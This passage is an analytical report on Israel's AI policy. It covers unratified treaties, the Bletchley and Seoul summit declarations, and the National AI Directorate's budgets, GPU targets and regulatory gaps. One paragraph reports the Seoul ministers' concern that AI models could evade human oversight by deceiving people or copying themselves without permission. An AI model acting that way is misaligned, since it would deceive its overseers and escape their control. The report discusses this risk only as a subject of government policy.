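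The treaty database shows that, more than two years after Gamliel welcomed the signature, her government had not ratified the treaty and so had not accepted its obligations. It would be unfair to read much into this. Norway, Britain, Japan and the United States have not ratified either, and the AI Policy recommended staying close to the rules of leading countries, which is a reason to wait for them. Israeli officials may also have done preparatory work inside ministries, which the database would not record.

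### Summit declarations and technology partnerships

Israel came closest to endorsing Netanyahu's concern about control in two non-binding documents. The first was the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at an AI safety summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Computer Weekly listed Israel among the signatories, along with China, which has not signed the Framework Convention. The declaration therefore came closer than the treaty to the cooperation between rivals that Netanyahu had called for at the UN about six weeks earlier.

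The declaration dealt with the most capable models and mentioned possible "serious, even catastrophic" harm from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the wording slightly better than expected but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. Netanyahu's phrase about machines controlling humans was blunter than the declaration's wording.

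In May 2024 Israel joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul. The ministers were more specific this time, recognising that severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They wanted to work with companies and others to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe. The two documents show that Israel accepted loss of control as a legitimate subject for governments, which it had not done in the AI Policy. Neither document obliged Israel to test models or to create a body able to test them.

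Israel's later technology partnerships focus instead on industrial and strategic cooperation. In December 2025 Israel joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to energy and data centres. Membership may do more for Israel's access to chips than for safety. The group resembles the alliance of like-minded states that Netanyahu proposed in California.

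## The National AI Directorate: mandate, money and results

At home, too, Netanyahu's cabinet has put most of its effort into making Israel stronger in AI. In September 2025 it gave that job to a new National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. By then Israel had produced two large national plans for AI and carried out very little of either.

### The plans of 2018 to 2020

In May 2018, on Netanyahu's instructions, the head of the National Security Council asked Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania for a plan to put Israel among the world's top five countries in AI and other core technologies. The two men had earlier designed the country's cyber security programme. Hundreds of volunteer experts worked on the plan for about two years, and the final report included a request for 10 billion shekels. Netanyahu saw a draft in May 2019. But the State Comptroller found in the November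 2024 audit that the recommendations never reached the cabinet or any other forum with the authority to decide on them.

Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist and Google executive, led the second attempt for the Telem Forum, in which the Defence Ministry, the Finance Ministry, the Innovation Authority and other public bodies pool money for research infrastructure. Her committee asked for about 5 billion shekels in December 2020. Successive cabinets approved about 1 billion in the 2021 and 2023 resolutions.

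Officials then struggled to spend even that. By the end of 2023 they had signed contracts for 220 million of the first 550 million shekels, and for only 30 million of the 270 million meant for powerful computers. They awarded about 50 scholarships, whereas Berry's committee had wanted 1,000. Netanyahu's opponents governed for more than half of this first phase, so he was only partly responsible for the slow start. His government was responsible for the second phase, and the bodies involved took a year and a half after the cabinet approved it to sign an agreement on how to carry it out.

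In the Hebrew text of the audit, the State Comptroller told the Innovation ministry to take the lead, as the cabinet had decided in 2021, and suggested that Netanyahu monitor its progress through the National Security Council. Netanyahu gave the lead to his own office instead. CTech reported an early proposal from that office for an AI council with five posts and 7 million shekels.

### The Nagel Committee

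The committee that Netanyahu appointed under Yaakov Nagel in 2025 was much more ambitious. Its other members were three former army and intelligence officers and two professors of computer science, Shmuel Peleg and Sarit Kraus. Netanyahu told them to report as quickly as possible, according to JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*.

They asked for at least 25 billion shekels over five years. About 18 billion was for computing and energy, including 60,000 advanced GPUs within two years, and most of the rest was for data, regulation, and training and recruiting people. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* described two of the larger projects. One was an "AI factory", a 250-megawatt data centre for training models that would cost 8.5 billion shekels. The other was a "sovereign" language model in Hebrew and English that Israel would control itself.

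Supporters argued that Israeli companies and researchers should not depend on foreign countries for computing power. Opponents replied that many companies would rent it over the internet anyway, and that the state was already getting a supercomputer. Critics also objected that the committee had no economists or ministry representatives, and that the Finance Ministry had not worked out where the money would come from. People familiar with the committee told Globes that its job was to think openly and creatively first and enter "a more orderly process" later. That is a sensible way to begin a plan, but it meant that nobody in the Finance Ministry had a stake in the 25 billion.

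### What the cabinet decided

The cabinet created the Directorate on 21 September 2025, in Resolution 3375. In October 2025, Rita Golstein-Galperin of the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem research centre, compared the resolution with the committee's report. She found that ministers had accepted the committee's design for a small body that coordinates ministries and does not run projects itself, but had put off nearly all the spending. They named no sum for the national plan and left Netanyahu's office to settle its budget with the finance minister. They also did not adopt the committee's target of doubling the number of people with advanced degrees in AI within five years.

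They also paid for the Directorate partly by cutting other ministries' posts and budgets. The committee had warned against this because it thought a body built from other bodies' resources would struggle to lead.

On 12 October Netanyahu's office announced that Erez Askal would head the Directorate. Askal, a reserve brigadier general, had commanded Unit 9900, the army's visual intelligence unit, and won the Israel Defence Prize for work on satellites. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* noted that he had never worked in the technology industry, had no scientific degree and was thought to lack experience of civilian affairs.

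Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* (2025) reported that the cabinet had promised to approve a national plan within 120 days, which would have meant by January 2026. In May 2026 the cabinet approved only a preliminary work plan. According to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*, the plan included money to attract Israeli researchers back from abroad, "acceleration centres" for practical uses of AI, and access for universities and the public sector to 5,000 of the most advanced GPUs a year from 2027 to 2032.

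The cabinet approved the national programme as Resolution 4255 on 16 June 2026, about five months late. According to the eight main provisions that Israel National News published, the cabinet set a national goal of 100,000 processing units and approved a quantum computer based as far as possible on Israeli technology. The other provisions cover training at every level from schools to the workplace, a body to plan for changes in the labour market, an AI institute, international partnerships, better public services, and a national effort in cyber security, deepfake detection, and robotics and other "physical AI".

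After Netanyahu launched the programme in August, Askal told reporters that eighth and ninth graders would get 30 hours of AI lessons a year. The Directorate would also bring home 100 scientists and look into a "physical AI city" with a hospital, a school and other public buildings.

The National Institute for Impact Oriented AI opened on 9 November, after the election. Its staff will work on problems such as fourth-grade mathematics, traffic jams on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. It aims to put five of its first ten projects into use within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). This is one of the Directorate's better ideas, because outsiders will be able to tell whether it worked.

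### Promises and provision

| | Promise | Provision by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 25 billion shekels over five years, or about 5 billion a year (Nagel Committee) | 3 billion for 2026, with no public breakdown |
| GPUs | 60,000 (Nagel Committee), then 100,000 (national programme) | About 4,000 in the national supercomputer |
| Staff | 25 to 30 | 20 |
| National language model | A model under Israeli control | A request for information from companies, but no developer |
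| Quantum computer | A national machine based on Israeli technology | A tender with no published budget |
| Returning scientists | 100 | Three commitments by August |

Published figures for the Directorate's budget differ because they cover different spending. News reports in 2025 gave it 120 million shekels, a number The Jerusalem Post was still using in November 2026. This covers the Directorate's salaries and its own activities, with 13 million for the end of 2025 and 107 million for 2026. From 2027 it falls to 15 million a year according to the Israel Democracy Institute, or 13 million according to The Jerusalem Post. Globes put the 2026 budget at 3 billion shekels, which is for programmes, especially computing.

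The 3 billion includes 1.1 billion that the cabinet had already approved for the committee that funds Israel's universities. Officials then moved that money into the Directorate's budget. The Directorate expected another 2.5 billion for processors, but the Finance Ministry said its budget would grow by only 1 billion. Without a breakdown, it is hard to say how much new money the government has added.

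The Directorate's budget, whatever the exact amount, is far too small to meet the headline target of 100,000 processors. Globes puts the price of Nvidia's newest processors at $135,000 each, so 100,000 would cost $13.5 billion. That is about 45 billion shekels at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025), or 15 times the Directorate's 2026 budget and nearly twice the total the Nagel Committee wanted over five years. The whole 2026 budget would buy about 6,600 processors if none of it went to buildings, electricity or staff.

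Globes reported that the Directorate and the Finance Ministry's accountants would probably settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for government and universities, and encourage private companies to buy up to 60,000 for industry. The cabinet's wording allows this because it set a goal for the country without promising that the government would buy the chips itself. But even if both purchases reached their maximum, Israel would have about 70,000 processors, including the 4,000 it already has.

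The existing supercomputer came from Berry's plan. Dutch-based Nebius runs it, and the Innovation Authority opened it to applications in January 2026. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) offers researchers and companies 1,000 GPUs at a discount over the coming years. The estimate of 4,000 probably refers to the whole machine, and the 1,000 to the part the state subsidises.

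The language model has a longer history of false starts. Globes reports that officials shelved the first Hebrew model when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, after spending millions of shekels. That account is incomplete, because the State Comptroller found that the Defence Ministry signed a 37-million-shekel contract for a Hebrew and Arabic model on 31 December 2023, the last day of the programme's first phase. In August 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, the Directorate announced that it would ask companies for information about building an Israeli foundation model, an early step that does not commit the government to anything.

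### Regulation, safety and control

The Directorate advises on regulation but has no power to regulate. The Jerusalem Post reported in October 2025 that, according to Netanyahu's office, the Directorate would give ministries "professional guidance and consultation" on regulation. The cabinet asked it to promote policy on regulation and ethics, and told its head to examine whether it needed powers set out in law. The Post reported in June 2026 that the Directorate wanted rules that would bring order to the field without stifling innovation.

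The Directorate's advisory mandate partly duplicates an older one, which *Government Resolution No. 212* gave the innovation minister along with responsibility for civilian cooperation with other countries. Globes complained in 2025 that the privacy authority, the cyber directorate and the Justice Ministry were drafting separate and sometimes contradictory rules. The Innovation Ministry opened a centre for AI regulation and policy, though a weaker one than the AI Policy had proposed. In July 2025 that centre and several other bodies announced a programme of regulatory sandboxes for AI.

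In the audit, the State Comptroller recommended that the Innovation and Justice ministries update the AI Policy's principles, in line with the Framework Convention among other things, and bring them to the cabinet. The Comptroller also told the ministries to consider either a general law like the European Union's or binding rules for particular sectors, and said that one or the other was necessary to protect the country from misuse of AI. Neither the June resolution's main provisions nor the August plan addressed this.

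They also contain nothing about testing advanced models or about loss of control. The nearest items are cyber security and deepfakes, which are real dangers but come from people misusing AI. News summaries can miss details of a resolution, though they would probably have mentioned a new testing body. Israel does not seem to have a public body that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The National Cyber Directorate might have some of the skills, but nobody has given it that job. If the government pays for its own foundation model, it will have another reason to want an evaluation body.

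Askal came closest to addressing the subject when he opened a conference at Tel Aviv University on 9 November 2026. He said Israel had to develop fair AI that people can trust, with clear responsibility for how systems work and what they produce. He called for using AI in cyber defence and for protecting AI systems against attack and misuse. Arutz Sheva, the Hebrew service of Israel National News, also reported that he wanted flexible regulation and a public and professional discussion of values and ethics.

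These are sensible aims, and securing AI systems helps against several dangers. But Askal announced no standard, test or institution to achieve them, and his main warning was about foreign control of AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, he said that AI would soon run electricity, water and health care, and that within five to seven years countries without a plan would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies. "Whoever controls it will control the switch of states," he said. Askal was worried about who would control AI, while Netanyahu had also worried in 2023 that nobody would control it.

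The two dangers call for different remedies. An Israeli model running on Israeli chips would protect the country if a foreign supplier cut it off, but it could be just as hard to control as an American one. The government has also been inconsistent about sovereignty. In August it was planning to put its own supercomputer abroad, because data centres take so long to build in Israel. Critics said this would make a vital resource dependent on a foreign state, which was also Askal's argument three months later.

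### Criticism and replies

Critics in the industry and the Finance Ministry have mostly attacked the Directorate for doing too little or duplicating what others already do. A senior industry source told Globes that the August plan was "a drop in the ocean", and the Finance Ministry's budget department thought it bombastic. The plan had no itemised budget, and Askal's staff spoke only of "dozens" or "hundreds" of millions of shekels for particular projects.

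The clearest case of overlap is quantum computing. On 20 July 2026 the Innovation Authority invited bids for a NIS 100 million national centre that would combine at least three quantum technologies and open them to industry and universities (Israel Innovation Authority, *NIS 100 Million to Establish A National Quantum Computing R&D Infrastructure*, 2026). A few weeks later the Directorate announced its own quantum project, which would also avoid relying on one technology and give researchers access through the cloud. The government had already chosen the Innovation Authority to lead quantum policy. The Directorate's main purpose is to coordinate, but a senior figure in the field told Globes that the lack of coordination was embarrassing potential foreign partners.

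The Directorate also took over from two experts who left their posts: Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist who advised the Innovation Authority's programme, and Ziv Katzir, who headed the Telem Forum.

Electricity may be the most urgent problem. In the summer of 2026 the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centres for four months while it reconsidered its rules. According to Globes, this froze dozens of projects and was one reason CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, decided not to enter Israel. The Directorate replied that it was working with the regulator and the Finance Ministry on new criteria, which would favour developers who could prove they had funding and access to the newest Nvidia chips. It was confident that Israel could supply 2 gigawatts, enough to meet most of the demand. Industry critics thought the Directorate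 should have acted before the freeze.

Askal argues that Israel should not try to copy the great powers. In June he said they were in a "crazy-paced arms race" over research, energy and models, while few people knew what to do with the results. He thinks Israel's advantage lies in applying AI to practical things like aircraft and drip irrigation. This focus on applications makes sense for a small country, and it fits the institute better than it fits the target of 100,000 GPUs. Israel National News reported that Askal said at the August launch that the Directorate already had "real results", but he gave no figures.

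Some officials also blame the Finance Ministry. They told Globes that only a few projects were approved because of the budget department's caution and political pressure from the coalition, so the plan became a mixed collection of projects. That is plausible, since the same ministry cut the processor budget.

The August publicity for the programme came less than three months before the election, and Netanyahu's party announced that one of its candidates, the entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky, would be responsible for AI in the next government. The launch helped the campaign. But the cabinet had created the Directorate more than a year before the vote, and if officials had met their January deadline, the programme would have come out well before the campaign.

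### The next government

Eisenkot and his partners do not seem to have said what they will do with the Directorate. Its senior staff had hoped its budget would rise after the election to about 5 billion shekels a year, the level the Nagel Committee proposed. They can no longer count on a prime minister who regards the Directorate as his own project.

The new cabinet could close the Directorate without going to the Knesset, because it exists only by government resolution. That doesn't make closure likely. The National Economic Council, which advises the prime minister, has worked without a statute since 2006, and the National Cyber Directorate has grown even though it has tried for more than a decade to get its powers into law without success. But the Innovation ministry's AI programme of 2022 ended after a change of government.

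The Directorate is also too new to judge by results. Its resolutions show what ministers wanted, and a 2026 budget of 3 billion shekels, compared with the 5 billion a year that the Nagel Committee proposed, shows roughly how much priority they gave it. The resolutions and budget do not show what officials actually spent, which in the first phase of Berry's plan was far less than the cabinet had approved. They also would not reveal any secret testing of advanced models by the army or the intelligence services.
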